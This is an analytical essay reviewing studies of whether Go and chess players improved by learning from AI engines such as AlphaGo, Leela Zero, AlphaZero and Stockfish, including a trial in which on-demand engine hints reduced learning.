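Asking players what they have learned would be less reliable. In an essay, tuesdaybornwhale describes meeting an old acquaintance who had reached the highest rank on a Go server and explained in detail how studying with an engine had helped him do it. His games clearly showed that he was using an engine in every one. The essay describes many such cheats who seem to believe that they still choose their own moves and are learning. They are an extreme case, but they show why a test of learning should remove the engine and use problems the person hasn't seen.

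### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero's ideas

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test in chess. The researchers extracted ideas from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, looked for ones that seemed absent from human games, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

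When AlphaZero examines a position, each layer of its neural network produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a set of weights on those numbers. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find the weights, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a worse line from the same search. They look for non-zero weights v that make

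|v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible, with v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of numbers after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the list after t moves of the worse one. The condition means that the concept is at least as strong throughout the line AlphaZero chose as in the worse one. For plans meant to avoid something, the inequality reverses. Keeping the sum small sets most of the weights to zero, so the concept depends on relatively few of the numbers.

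The researchers looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. Such positions are likely to involve ideas that the program learned late in its training. The search produced far more candidate concepts than anyone could teach, so they filtered them twice.

The researchers first filtered the concepts by testing whether another program could learn them. For each concept, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating it. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

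As a second filter, the researchers tested each concept's novelty by checking whether they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games. They dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts at this step, which left about 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

The grandmasters then worked through three phases. In the first, they tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, and didn't tell the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

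| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(For the fourth player the paper gives a gain of 6 points, which would be right for 7 of 16.)

All four grandmasters improved, and they can't have done it by remembering AlphaZero's moves, because the puzzles in the third phase were new. The study therefore avoids the main weakness of the Go tests. The grandmasters may still have learned something much less specific than the concepts.

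The statistical evidence is also weaker than the reported figures make it look. The players did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors from zero. But with 8 improvements, 2 declines and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the ordinary standard error across the concepts can't be lower than about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors from zero. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, but with so few puzzles the possibility isn't remote. The player with the lowest initial score gained the most, which would also happen if that player had been unlucky on the first set.

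The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. After seeing a dozen solutions in which the natural move was wrong, a grandmaster might distrust natural moves and search longer for strange ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that players at this level look for unusual ideas all the time, so a reminder should affect them less than it would weaker players. That is reasonable, but it's a guess about the size of the effect.

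As a control, the researchers had trained some copies of the student program on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These copies learned the concept much more slowly than copies trained on positions that illustrated it. The grandmaster study could have used the same kind of control, with a second group studying AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. If that group had improved as much as the first on the third set, the gain would have come from a general lesson about how AlphaZero plays.

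In the tests with the program, students trained on a concept's positions also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did. The concept's positions were apparently good chess lessons in general. The grandmasters may have scored higher for the same reason, without having grasped the particular concept.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the free chess site Lichess, raises a different objection. It suggests that the four players missed some of AlphaZero's moves because they couldn't calculate as far, not because they lacked the idea. It names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

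In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to its usual square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance slightly weakens the Black king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which is normally a terrible trade. Here it leaves White better if the pawn has advanced, but loses if it hasn't.

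Every grandmaster knows the idea of provoking a weakness, but it is hard to see several moves in advance that this tiny weakness will decide whether a queen sacrifice works. Lichess's explanation therefore accounts well for the low scores in the first phase. It accounts less well for the improvement of the player who studied this concept, from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4, because a grandmaster's ability to calculate wouldn't change much after a few examples. The examples may have taught the player where to focus their calculation, and much of what strong players call understanding is knowing where to do that.

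It is hard to say more because nobody can state exactly what the concepts are. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in this puzzle as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term aims, but they concede that the link between its examples isn't obvious. The grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "not natural", but their admiration for the moves doesn't show that they could explain the principle to someone else.

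### Passing on a strategy that a machine found

An idea from an engine can change how a game is played only if the people who learn it can pass it on to others. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people pass on AI-discovered strategies, using 1,155 participants recruited online and a puzzle that rewards a counterintuitive strategy.

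Each puzzle was a network of 12 nodes joined by 30 one-way links. A player made ten moves along the links, each of which added 0, 100, 200 or 400 points or took away 50. Players could see only the links leading out of the current node and the nodes already visited. They could reach the links worth 400 only by first taking at least three losses. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points, while one who took the three losses first could earn up to 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650.

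The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. The machines ran a small neural network that had learned the game by trial and error on 1,000 puzzles; this training took about five minutes, and first-generation humans practised on six puzzles.

From the second generation on, people saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. They watched the chosen player solve a puzzle, repeated the moves, and then tried the same puzzle themselves. After four rounds, they solved four new puzzles, and the next generation could learn from those solutions. No puzzle appeared in more than one of a player's trials, so remembering a particular path was useless.

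People almost never found the strategy without help. Of the 600 people in the all-human populations, one discovered it and four others then learned it. In every population that began with machines, at least one person in the next generation learned it. In 9 of those 15 populations, some people in every later generation still used it, up to three generations after anyone had been able to watch a machine. It died out in the other six.

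The strategy spread because people chose whom to copy based on their scores. About 87% picked the highest scorer available, and 90% of those who could learn from a machine did so. By the last generation, every player in these populations had learned from a machine, either directly or through other people.

Average scores were about 405 points higher than in the all-human populations in the second generation, and about 229 points higher in the fifth. The strategy may have been slowly fading, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. A population counted among the nine if its best players kept scoring above 2,000, regardless of how the rest scored, so not everyone in them necessarily used the strategy.

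Brinkmann and colleagues also asked people to describe their approach in writing, and didn't show these descriptions to later players. In each generation that followed the machines, between 30% and 50% of people mentioned accepting losses on purpose. Almost nobody in the all-human populations did, except in the one where someone had discovered the strategy. Many people could therefore state the strategy and apply it to new puzzles, which is much better evidence of understanding than a high score. The others may have followed the strategy without being able to describe it, or not adopted it at all.

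Brinkmann and colleagues name three conditions for a machine's strategy to last among people. The strategy must be hard for people to discover on their own, or the machine adds nothing. It must also be easy enough to learn and teach, and its advantage must be visible so that people choose to copy those who use it.

A further simulation of these conditions had 20 generations of 20 agents. In the early generations, five of the agents were machines that could explore far more than the rest. The strategy disappeared when it was hard to pass on, or when rewards were so noisy that agents couldn't tell who was doing well.

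The experiment shows that such strategies can last, but it gives little evidence of how often they do. In pilot versions, people found the simpler strategies without a machine, while strategies that needed long, exact sequences were too difficult to learn and pass on. The researchers adjusted the task until it fell between the two, but no one makes such an adjustment to the strategies an engine finds in a real game.

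Corner patterns in Go meet the three conditions well. Professionals had overlooked or rejected some of them for generations, the sequences are short, and the same corners come up in game after game. The advantage of these patterns would be almost invisible in game results, since even a much better opening raises a professional's chance of winning by only a few percentage points. In the simulation, such noisy rewards can stop a good strategy from spreading. An engine removes most of the noise by scoring the move itself.

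Middle-game ideas meet the second condition much less well, because the positions rarely repeat and nobody can reduce the right move to a short sequence. AlphaZero's chess concepts have the same problem. The strategy that survived in the experiment can be stated in one sentence, "take three losses first", but the grandmasters in DeepMind's study learned from examples of ideas that even the researchers struggled to put into words. None of the grandmasters had to teach what they learned to another player.

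## Did access to training tools cause the gains, and who gained most?

Access to engines is the most likely cause of the better openings in Go. Players improved when they could run an engine themselves, but not when they could only study AlphaGo's games, and the groups that probably used engines most also improved most. But none of these comparisons has a clean control group. A randomised trial in chess shows that learners can use engine help in ways that hold them back.

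### Published games and working engines

Shin and colleagues compare Korean professionals' play after AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 and after the release of Leela Zero in October 2017. The players improved clearly only after Leela Zero's release, when they could see an engine's analysis of each position as well as its moves. Shin and colleagues conclude that players did not learn much from a superhuman engine's actions until they could observe its "reasoning processes".

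This argument depends on a sharp second date, but Choi and colleagues date the first strong public engine to February 2017, eight months earlier. In their trend model, players were already losing 0.22 points less win rate per move that spring and about 0.35 points less that summer. Shin and colleagues include that spring and summer in the AlphaGo period, but they make up only about a third of its nineteen months. Gains of this size would therefore improve the average for the whole period by about 0.1 points, which is hard to see on a chart. The different dates make the two studies look less consistent than they are. In both, players improved very little in the first year after AlphaGo's victory, when they had its games but no comparable engine.

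Players may have needed time to absorb AlphaGo's ideas. For most of 2016 they had only a handful of its games. Its sixty online games against top professionals came out in January 2017, a few weeks before the Leela update, so a delayed effect of those games would look much like an effect of the engine. But the improvement kept growing until the end of 2019, and players are unlikely to have learned something new every quarter for almost three years from a small, fixed set of published games.

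### Explanation or sheer exposure?

Leela Zero gave players both more information and a different kind of information, and the essayist Henrik Karlsson suspects that the amount mattered more. He noticed on internet forums that people using Lizzie, a program that displays Leela Zero's analysis, paid little attention to the engine's reasoning and mostly looked for moves where the win rate suddenly dropped. He suggests that players improved through "massive input learning", in which they study large amounts of engine play and absorb its patterns without explanations. On this view, the rules of thumb that make Go simple enough for humans to reason about had been holding players back.

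Karlsson sees the same shift in chess. He says young grandmasters reached that level largely by playing ten or more hours of online speed chess a day, but he gives no source.

In a reply under the essay, polytope, an amateur of middling dan rank (the higher amateur grades), objects that casual players on a forum are a poor guide to how strong players study. The professional Michael Redmond, for example, explores many variations in his online broadcasts and relates them to positions he knows. polytope also explains that a single engine move teaches little because a small change nearby can make a different move best, so a player who sees only the move can't tell when to use it again.

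Players with an engine can test replies that the engine's own continuation leaves out. Suppose the engine recommends a move that seems to have an obvious refutation. The player can try the refutation, see from the engine's answer that it fails because of one particular stone, and know to look for a similar stone in other games. AlphaGo's published games did not allow this, because players could not see how AlphaGo would answer a different reply.

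polytope adds that the two explanations are compatible. A player who explores dozens of such lines gets a great deal of input, and may learn from it mainly by recognising patterns. This seems right to me. "Reasoning" is in any case a generous word for what Leela Zero displays, since it lists moves and numbers without saying why one move is better than another.

The Go records can't show whether players gained from having more information or a different kind, because Leela Zero provided both at once. An experiment could test this by having one group study thousands of engine games without analysis while another spends the same number of hours exploring positions with an engine. The closest study is a small chess experiment, *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020), which compared engine hints with and without reasons. Its 68 online recruits were not experts, and they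 trained for three days on positions that took about six moves to play out, which is too unlike professional study to settle the question.

### Players with less access to engines

South Korean men must serve in the military for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. While serving, professional Go players can enter at most about one tournament a month, and they lack the time and powerful computers needed to study with engines. Shin and colleagues compared players who were serving, and had been without engines for at least six months, with all other players. After Leela Zero's release, the other players did significantly better in most months. Among the soldiers, only April 2018 stood out.

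That is weak evidence that the soldiers failed to improve. They played few games, so the monthly estimates are imprecise and could easily miss a real gain. Shin and colleagues report that a difference-in-differences estimate, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other, supports their result. This removes any constant disadvantage of military service, such as lack of practice. But after 2017 soldiers were also cut off from fellow players who had learned from engines, so they missed what they might have learned from them.

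Choi and colleagues compared players by age instead. Players under 27 when Leela's update came out improved by 0.203 points per move more than older players (standard error 0.031). When they divided players into three age groups, the youngest gained 0.338 points more than the oldest, and the middle group 0.248 points more. They expected this pattern because younger people tend to trust algorithms more and have grown up with similar software.

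But age may be a proxy for something other than engine use. Younger professionals may study longer hours or give up old habits more readily, whatever the source of the new ideas. Young professionals also led the upheaval in openings in the 1930s, when there were no engines.

Younger players might also have pulled ahead simply because they were still maturing. The difference between the age groups in openings stayed about the same in 2015 and 2016, so there was no sign of this in openings then. Afterwards, younger players' chance of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points relative to older players'. Their better opening moves account for only about 19% of that rise, so something besides openings was probably changing too.

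The moves that younger players chose are hard to explain unless they had studied with engines. The share of their moves that matched Leela Zero's first choice rose by 3.1 percentage points more than it did for older players, while the share in its top five rose by only 1.8 points more. The remaining 1.3 points must come from younger players replacing the engine's second to fifth choices with its first. Players who had merely become stronger would mostly have replaced bad moves with good ones, and would have had little reason to replace a good move with one the engine rates slightly higher.

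The improvement was also largest in games between two young players and smallest in games between two older ones. Choi and colleagues take this as further evidence of learning from engines. Memorisation explains the pattern at least as well, because players can follow a prepared sequence for longer when both have prepared it.

Choi and colleagues also found significantly larger gains among Chinese and South Korean players than among Japanese players, who they believe had less exposure to engines. AlphaGo played no match in Japan, and Google searches for it scored 4 there, compared with 100 in China and 92 in South Korea. An expert they interviewed said the Japanese regard Go as an art form, which may have made them slower to adopt engines. But searches for AlphaGo measure public curiosity rather than how professionals train. With only three countries, other differences in how they train players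 could also have produced this result.

### Chess computers as training partners

Chess offers a better natural experiment, though with much older machines. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses the fact that chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but remained practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. The Soviet Union made no competitive models, and from 1979 a Western embargo on electronics kept foreign ones out. By 1987, more than a million West Germans had access to a chess computer.

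Gaessler and Piezunka followed about 20,000 tournament players from 1970 to 2000. Western players pulled ahead after 1977 and Soviet players caught up after 1989, as expected if chess computers helped. The two groups had shown no systematic difference in trend before 1977. Access to chess computers raised a player's Elo rating by about 11 points on average, enough to score about 1.6 more points per 100 games against a previously equal opponent.

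The true effect was probably larger than estimated, because Western players mostly played one another and Elo ratings don't capture gains that both opponents share. The researchers also had to treat everyone in a region as having access, whether or not they owned a machine, which lowers the estimate further. In games between Western and Soviet players, access increased the chance of winning by 6 percentage points. This adds 3 to 6 points per 100 games, depending on whether the extra wins replaced draws or losses.

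Average centipawn loss, which doesn't depend on the opponents' strength, gives weaker support. It fell by only 0.36 centipawns per move, with a standard error of 0.30. The fall was larger in games with White (0.71) than with Black (0.38), though the difference isn't statistically significant. A larger fall with White would fit training with early machines, which always opened the same way when they had White, so their owners usually took White themselves.

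Other events could have affected Soviet players after 1989, as the country opened up and then broke apart. Gaessler and Piezunka therefore also compared players within the same region and year. Those rated below the best available computer benefited most. When they repeated the analysis as if the computers had been 250 or 500 points stronger, the effect shrank, as expected if the computers' actual strength mattered. They sorted players by the same yearly rating they were trying to explain, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

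The chess computers seem to have helped by substituting for human training partners, who were scarce. Gaessler and Piezunka had no data on players' training partners, so they used the number of chess events per player in each country as a rough measure of opportunities to practise. Where that number was one standard deviation higher, the benefit of access was about a quarter smaller. Players with access also entered fewer tournaments, perhaps because they no longer needed them for practice.

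Machines were imperfect substitutes for human training partners because they rarely made the sudden mistakes that tired or distracted people make. An opponent's blunder raised the chance of winning by 32 percentage points for players without access to the machines, and by about 3 points less for players with access. Gaessler and Piezunka conclude that people who train with machines get less practice at exploiting human mistakes. But players with access may instead have gained less from a blunder because they were already winning more often. Even in games where the opponent blundered, players with access were about 5 points more likely to win than those without.

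Gaessler and Piezunka's chess results agree with what Choi and colleagues found in Go, since in both games players improved only when the machine was stronger than they were. Choi and colleagues see a contrast, because they found no improvement among Go professionals after the release of Crazy Stone, an older program they date to 2015, even though its Elo rating of just under 2,000 was similar to that of some chess computers that did help. But Go and chess ratings are not equivalent. Crazy Stone was far weaker than Go professionals, while Gaessler and Piezunka's sample included chess players rated as low as 1,800, who could learn from a machine rated 2,000.

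This also helps to explain what changed in 2017. Early chess computers gave a single reply and no evaluation of the alternatives, so they served as practice opponents. Go professionals already had strong opponents, but they had no person or program that could reliably tell them a familiar move was wrong.

### Did weaker or stronger players gain more?

Karlsson wrote that, within a few years of AlphaGo, the weakest professionals were better than the strongest had been before it. He withdrew this claim after the writer Gwern pointed out that he had misread a chart. He had taken the band around the line to show the range of players, when it showed the uncertainty in the average.

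Something close to the withdrawn claim may be true for opening moves alone, because the average improvement eventually exceeded the gap between professionals ranked 1,000 places apart. If low-ranked players improved as much as everyone else, many of them were giving up less in the opening by 2019 than the best players had in 2015.

Choi and colleagues report that weaker players gained more from engines, but the difference is small in percentage terms. The largest improvement was 44.8% among the top tenth of players and 49.3% among the bottom fifth. Since weaker players started with larger losses, even the same percentage improvement would have given them a larger gain in points.

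A second analysis in the same study also shows larger gains at the bottom, but it ranks individual openings by quality, not players by skill. The bottom of that ranking includes champions' worst openings too, so the result shows that bad openings improved but not whether weaker players gained more.

The study of corner patterns seems to suggest the opposite. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of players and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth. In 2003, the same patterns had accounted for 4.0% and 2.5%. Choi and colleagues argue that stronger players could make better use of the new patterns. An engine doesn't explain why a pattern works, and it takes skill to see the reason and to play well afterwards. They haven't tested this explanation directly. Top players may also use the same patterns because they study more or often play one another.

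The two findings are compatible because a player's gain depends on both how often they use a new pattern and how much better it is than their old one. For example, a strong player's old pattern might lose 2 points of win rate and a weaker player's 4, while the new pattern loses none. If the strong player uses the new pattern in two thirds of games, they gain an average of 1.3 points per game. The weaker player gains an average of 2 points by using it in only half.

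The best players changed their openings most, but weaker players had more to gain from each change. Both groups improved by nearly the same percentage.

### Hints on demand in chess training

Professionals decide for themselves how to use an engine, so we can't tell from their games which ways of using it work best. Comparisons of ordinary players have the same problem. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) examined whether players on the chess site Lichess played more accurately against people if they had used an engine to analyse more of their games against programs. The total number of games analysed had no clear association with accuracy. Analysing more losses was associated with greater accuracy in one statistical model, but not clearly in another. Players who choose to study their losses are probably keener to improve anyway, so even the positive result may not be due to the engine.

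Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani avoided this problem by randomly assigning chess-club members to two versions of a training program. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that the 216 participants had trained for at least a year and that about half were 18 or younger. For twelve weeks they practised at home against an engine adjusted to their level.

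In both versions, the program alerted players when a position contained an important opportunity but didn't show them the move. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the best move or revealed and explained the one they had missed. The only difference, Poulidis explains in *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, was that one group also had a button that revealed the best move at any time, along with the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

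| | Alerts only | Alerts and button |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement after twelve weeks | 64% | 30% |
| Requests for the best move per game, first week | none possible | about 5 |
| Requests for the best move per game, last week | none possible | about 11 |

Players with the button did better in training games and worse when they had to play without help. The difference was still there in tests several weeks after the training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*

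Both groups improved, but the button reduced how much players learned. Glessmer notes that both groups learned more than club members who had not used the program. That comparison wasn't randomised, and people who volunteer for twelve weeks of training may be more eager to learn. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that alerts alone are better than alerts with answers on demand, but only weak evidence about how much either adds to ordinary practice.

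Part of the loss came from practising less. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that players with the button completed 24% fewer training games, and that many said using it made their training feel less rewarding. If learning were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have cut the improvement from 64% to about 49%. The further drop to 30% would then mean they also learned less from each game.

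Poulidis and his colleagues think this happened because the button let players skip the effort that builds skill. Most of the harm came from asking for help in positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. Asking for help with trivial or hopelessly hard positions made little difference. This part of the evidence is less secure than the main result because the players chose when to press the button.

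Many players knew they were relying on the button too much. When the researchers asked what help they would want in future training, 40% of the group with the button chose no tips at all, more than chose any other option. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial lost less from having the button, but they still learned less than similar players without it. Stronger players did not lose less than beginners.

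Go professionals have unlimited use of the equivalent of this button at home, and their openings still improved, probably because they often consult the engine after choosing a move themselves. Shin Jin-seo has described how engines replaced the discussions in which players looked for mistakes in a finished game. In such a review, the player has already struggled with the position, much as the players who received only alerts had to move before they saw the answer. Professionals also earn their living in matches where they can't ask for help, so they have a stronger reason to practise without it.

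A further trial could test this directly by showing every player the same engine analysis, half of them before they move and half only afterwards.

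## Did chess players improve in the same way?

Chess players make better moves than they used to, but researchers have found no jump like the one in professional Go. Elite play improved over decades, fastest in the 1990s, when home computers, game databases and the internet were all spreading. Draws became more common after Stockfish gained a neural network in 2020. This may mean that ordinary tournament players got better, but the pandemic happened in the same months and could also explain the change. Most claims about novelty and uniformity in chess are opinions, and there are very few measurements of either.

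### No single date

The best Go program available to players went from far weaker than professionals to roughly their level or above within about two years. Chess engines overtook people much more slowly. *Computers and chess masters* tracks the best publicly available engine each year, using ratings from the Swedish Computer Chess Association. The best engine reached 2,712 in 2002, about the rating of the top human player in 1985. It reached 2,872 in 2006, a rating Magnus Carlsen matched in 2013. Engine and human ratings are only roughly comparable, so these years are approximate.

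The date also depends on the player. A club player could already learn from the chess computers of the 1980s, as Gaessler and Piezunka found, while a world champion had little to gain from an engine until around 2000. By the time neural-network engines arrived, elite players had been training with superhuman engines for more than a decade.

### A century of elite games

*Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020) provides the longest record of playing quality. It compares 1.6 million moves with a chess engine's choices, using more than 24,000 games that world champions and their opponents played between 1890 and 2014. The engine was Stockfish 8, according to Nautilus' *Scientists Analyzed 24,000 Chess Matches to Understand Cognition* (2020), and the comparison left out opening and endgame moves that players know from memory.

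Chess performance rose steadily through the twentieth century and more steeply in the 1990s. It also shifted towards younger ages. Strittmatter and colleagues associate this shift with cohort effects (differences between generations) rather than period effects (changes in everyone's play at the same time). Separating age, cohort and period effects takes extra assumptions, because a player's birth year is the calendar year minus the player's age. But the result suggests that computers changed how young people learned chess more than they changed the play of established masters. In Go, by contrast, established professionals improved within months.

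Engines are only one possible reason for the improvement in chess. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that modern professionals play many more games than those of a century ago, so they have more experience at any given age. Positions also became simpler over the period, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Cognitive Abilities Of Humans Peak At The Age Of 35*. Players may have made fewer mistakes partly because they faced easier decisions. In Go, positions became more complicated, which makes the improvement there more impressive.

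World championship matches show no obvious break either. Anbarci and Ismail (2024), in *AI-powered mechanisms as judges*, propose breaking ties in favour of the player who lost less through mistakes. They used Stockfish 16 to add up each player's losses from mistakes, measured in pawns, in the nine undisputed title matches that ended level. The matches differed in length, so this table shows the average loss per player per game.

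| Match | Games | Pawns lost per player per game |
|---|---|---|
| 1910, Schlechter–Lasker | 10 | 10.1 |
| 1951, Botvinnik–Bronstein | 24 | 8.1 |
| 1954, Botvinnik–Smyslov | 24 | 4.9 |
| 1987, Kasparov–Karpov | 24 | 3.8 |
| 2004, Leko–Kramnik | 14 | 5.0 |
| 2006, Topalov–Kramnik | 12 | 11.3 |
| 2012, Anand–Gelfand | 12 | 3.6 |
| 2016, Karjakin–Carlsen | 12 | 3.4 |
| 2018, Carlsen–Caruana | 12 | 2.3 |

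Kasparov and Karpov lost almost as little in 1987 as the players of 2012 and 2016. The worst figure is from 2006, when engines had already overtaken people, and most of it is due to Kramnik, who lost 229.8 pawns in that match after losing 22.4 in the longer match of 2004. A few positions can cause a difference that large, because an engine's score may change by many pawns when a player misses a win.

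The 2018 figure is the lowest. All twelve games of that match were drawn, but they averaged about 55 moves, calculated from Carlsen's total loss of 27.5 pawns and average loss of 4.13 centipawns per move. The players made few costly mistakes over long games, though one match can't establish a trend.

### Juniors improved suddenly, the top players did not

*Computers and chess masters* uses a much larger sample, 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021, and a formal test for breaks. About half the moves were by the twenty highest-rated players in the world, the twenty highest-rated under 20 and the twenty highest-rated over 65, and the rest were by their opponents. The researchers scored the moves with Stockfish 16, then used a statistical model to look for years in which the quality of play jumped or began to change at a different rate.

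Juniors' accuracy jumped around 1999, and nearly all of the model's estimates of the date fall between 1998 and 2000. The accuracy of the top twenty players began to rise in the mid-1990s and levelled off in the early 2010s, with no significant break. Accuracy among players over 65 appears to jump in the mid-2010s, but few of them had played much before then, so the change may only reflect better data.

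The juniors' jump came a few years before engines overtook the best players. Engines could still have caused it, because the juniors were rated about 200 points below the top twenty and could learn from weaker engines. But a teenager in 1999 could also study databases of master games and play opponents on the internet, neither of which required a strong engine.

The record age for earning the grandmaster title, the highest in chess, fell sharply in the same period. Bobby Fischer's record of 15 years and 6 months stood from 1958 until 1991. By 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months, and over the next two decades it fell by only three months. The record depends on a few exceptional children, but the timing of its fall fits the jump among juniors.

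The study found no gain from neural-network engines. The top players and juniors played worse in 2020 and 2021, and the researchers think shorter time limits and playing tournaments from home may be why. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, an earlier analysis of 2.8 million decisions, had reported that these engines considerably benefited adult elite players. The later paper did not find this benefit in its larger sample, although its introduction still includes the earlier result.

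The later paper also reports a correlation of 0.75 between the strength of the best engine and the accuracy of the top twenty players. This is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, since almost any two things that rose over those 37 years would be correlated.

The two long-run studies disagree about how much players improved. Between 1995 and 2010, the share of moves matching the engine's choice rose by more than 8% in the games of world champions and their opponents, but by only about 2% among the top twenty players. The study of the top twenty suggests that the other study's sample may have been too narrow. If so, the acceleration of the 1990s was much weaker across the elite than the champions' games suggest.

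Both studies also omit much of the opening, where Go professionals improved most. *Computers and chess masters* drops the first ten moves of each game because elite players have usually memorized them. This excludes some of what players learned from engines at home, but chess preparation often runs well past move ten, so a large gain should still have been visible.

The simplest explanation for the difference from Go is that elite chess players had less left to learn. Before neural networks, the best chess engines were already about 200 points above the best players. The researchers put the further gain from neural networks at less than 30 points, while Ben-Moshe and Genesove cite a figure of about 130 for Stockfish 12 over the previous version. Both figures are far smaller than the rise of more than 2,000 points in Go.

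### More draws, but the same ratings

The most interesting evidence about ordinary tournament players comes from their game results. Ratings measure only differences between players, so they can't show a gain that all players share, but in chess such a gain can lead to more draws. Ben-Moshe and Genesove examined 3.92 million games in which each player had at least 90 minutes for the first forty moves. They compared the five years up to February 2020 with September 2021 to November 2023, excluding the months when the pandemic stopped most tournaments.

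Draws rose from about 24% of games to 28%. Among players with the same ratings as before, draws rose by an average of 4.3 percentage points, while wins for White fell by 1.7 points and wins for Black by 2.5. The median rating fell slightly, from 1,951 to 1,928, which if anything should have meant fewer draws.

Among pairs of players who met in both periods with the same player taking White, the draw rate rose by 4.0 points after Ben-Moshe and Genesove adjusted for changes in rating. The increase therefore doesn't come from changes in who played whom.

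To convert draws into playing strength, they asked what ratings would have produced the later results before the pandemic. They estimated the chance of a draw in each period for every combination of A, the average of the two players' ratings, and D, the difference between them. They then searched for the numbers a and b that came closest to making

later draw chance at (A, D) = earlier draw chance at (a + bA, bD).

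This is the same as replacing each player's rating R with a + bR. The best fit is 559.9 + 0.792R, so a rating of 2,000 after the pandemic matches 2,144 before it, and 1,700 matches 1,906. Before the pandemic, a third of the players were rated below 1,700, and 63% were rated below 1,906.

The conversion removes about 94% of the squared difference between the draw rates of the two periods. It does almost as well for wins by White and by Black, although Ben-Moshe and Genesove fitted it only to draws. In the later period, the results of a player rated 2,000 look like those of a stronger player in the earlier period.

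Ratings could stay the same because they respond only to a player's expected score, which is 1/2 + (w − l)/2, where w and l are the chances of winning and losing. If both chances fall by two percentage points, the chance of a draw rises by four points but the expected score doesn't change.

Players also kept their relative ranks. Ben-Moshe and Genesove predicted players' ranks three years ahead and found almost the same pattern across the pandemic as before it. If only some players had benefited, they should have moved ahead of others who started at the same level. The researchers therefore conclude that the gain was spread across all ratings.

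They think the likely cause is Stockfish 12, which came out in September 2020 and runs on an ordinary laptop. Engines were already far stronger than people, but players sometimes doubted the engines' evaluations, especially in blocked positions where plans matter more than calculation. Stockfish 12's neural network removed most of that doubt, so players could concentrate on understanding the engine's moves instead of questioning them.

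### Was it the engine or the pandemic?

The timing fits Stockfish 12 and the pandemic equally well. The monthly draw rate reached a new high in November 2020, and in 36 of the 38 months from October 2020 it was higher than in any month before the pandemic. In those months, players were also returning from a long break during which many had played and studied online.

Lack of practice or caution after the pandemic break is unlikely to explain the rise, because players should have returned to their old habits, yet the draw rate was still increasing in 2023. Ben-Moshe and Genesove found no rule change that would explain it. They can't rule out a lasting change in how players treat risk or draw offers, or better play that came from months of online practice rather than from the new engine. Their data don't include the moves or show who used an engine.

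Lower down the rating scale, draws are also a poor measure of strength. The table shows games between two players with the same rating.

| Rating of both players | Draws before the pandemic | Increase afterwards, in percentage points | Matching earlier rating in the overall fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 27% | 2.4 | 1,906 |
| 1,900 | 29% | 3.9 | 2,065 |
| 2,100 | 32% | 5.8 | 2,223 |
| 2,300 | 40% | 4.8 | 2,382 |

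Players rated 1,900 drew only about two more games per 100 than players rated 1,700, so a small change in behaviour looks like a large gain in skill. If players rated 1,700 agreed to a draw in one more game out of forty, their estimated rating under this method would rise by roughly 200 points.

A gain of that size would be extraordinary. The estimated gain is also largest for weaker players, which is odd. The previous Stockfish could already detect many of the mistakes made by a player rated 1,700, who had little reason to doubt its analysis. If the new engine helped by settling doubts about subtle positions, the strongest players should have gained most, but the top twenty showed no gain.

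The larger gain among weaker players may partly reflect a change in who was playing. If weaker players had really narrowed the gap in skill, stronger players should now score less against the same opponents at the same rating difference. In the full sample, a player with a 200-point rating advantage did score about 0.03 points less per game than before when the two ratings averaged 2,000. Among pairs who had met before, the change was close to zero.

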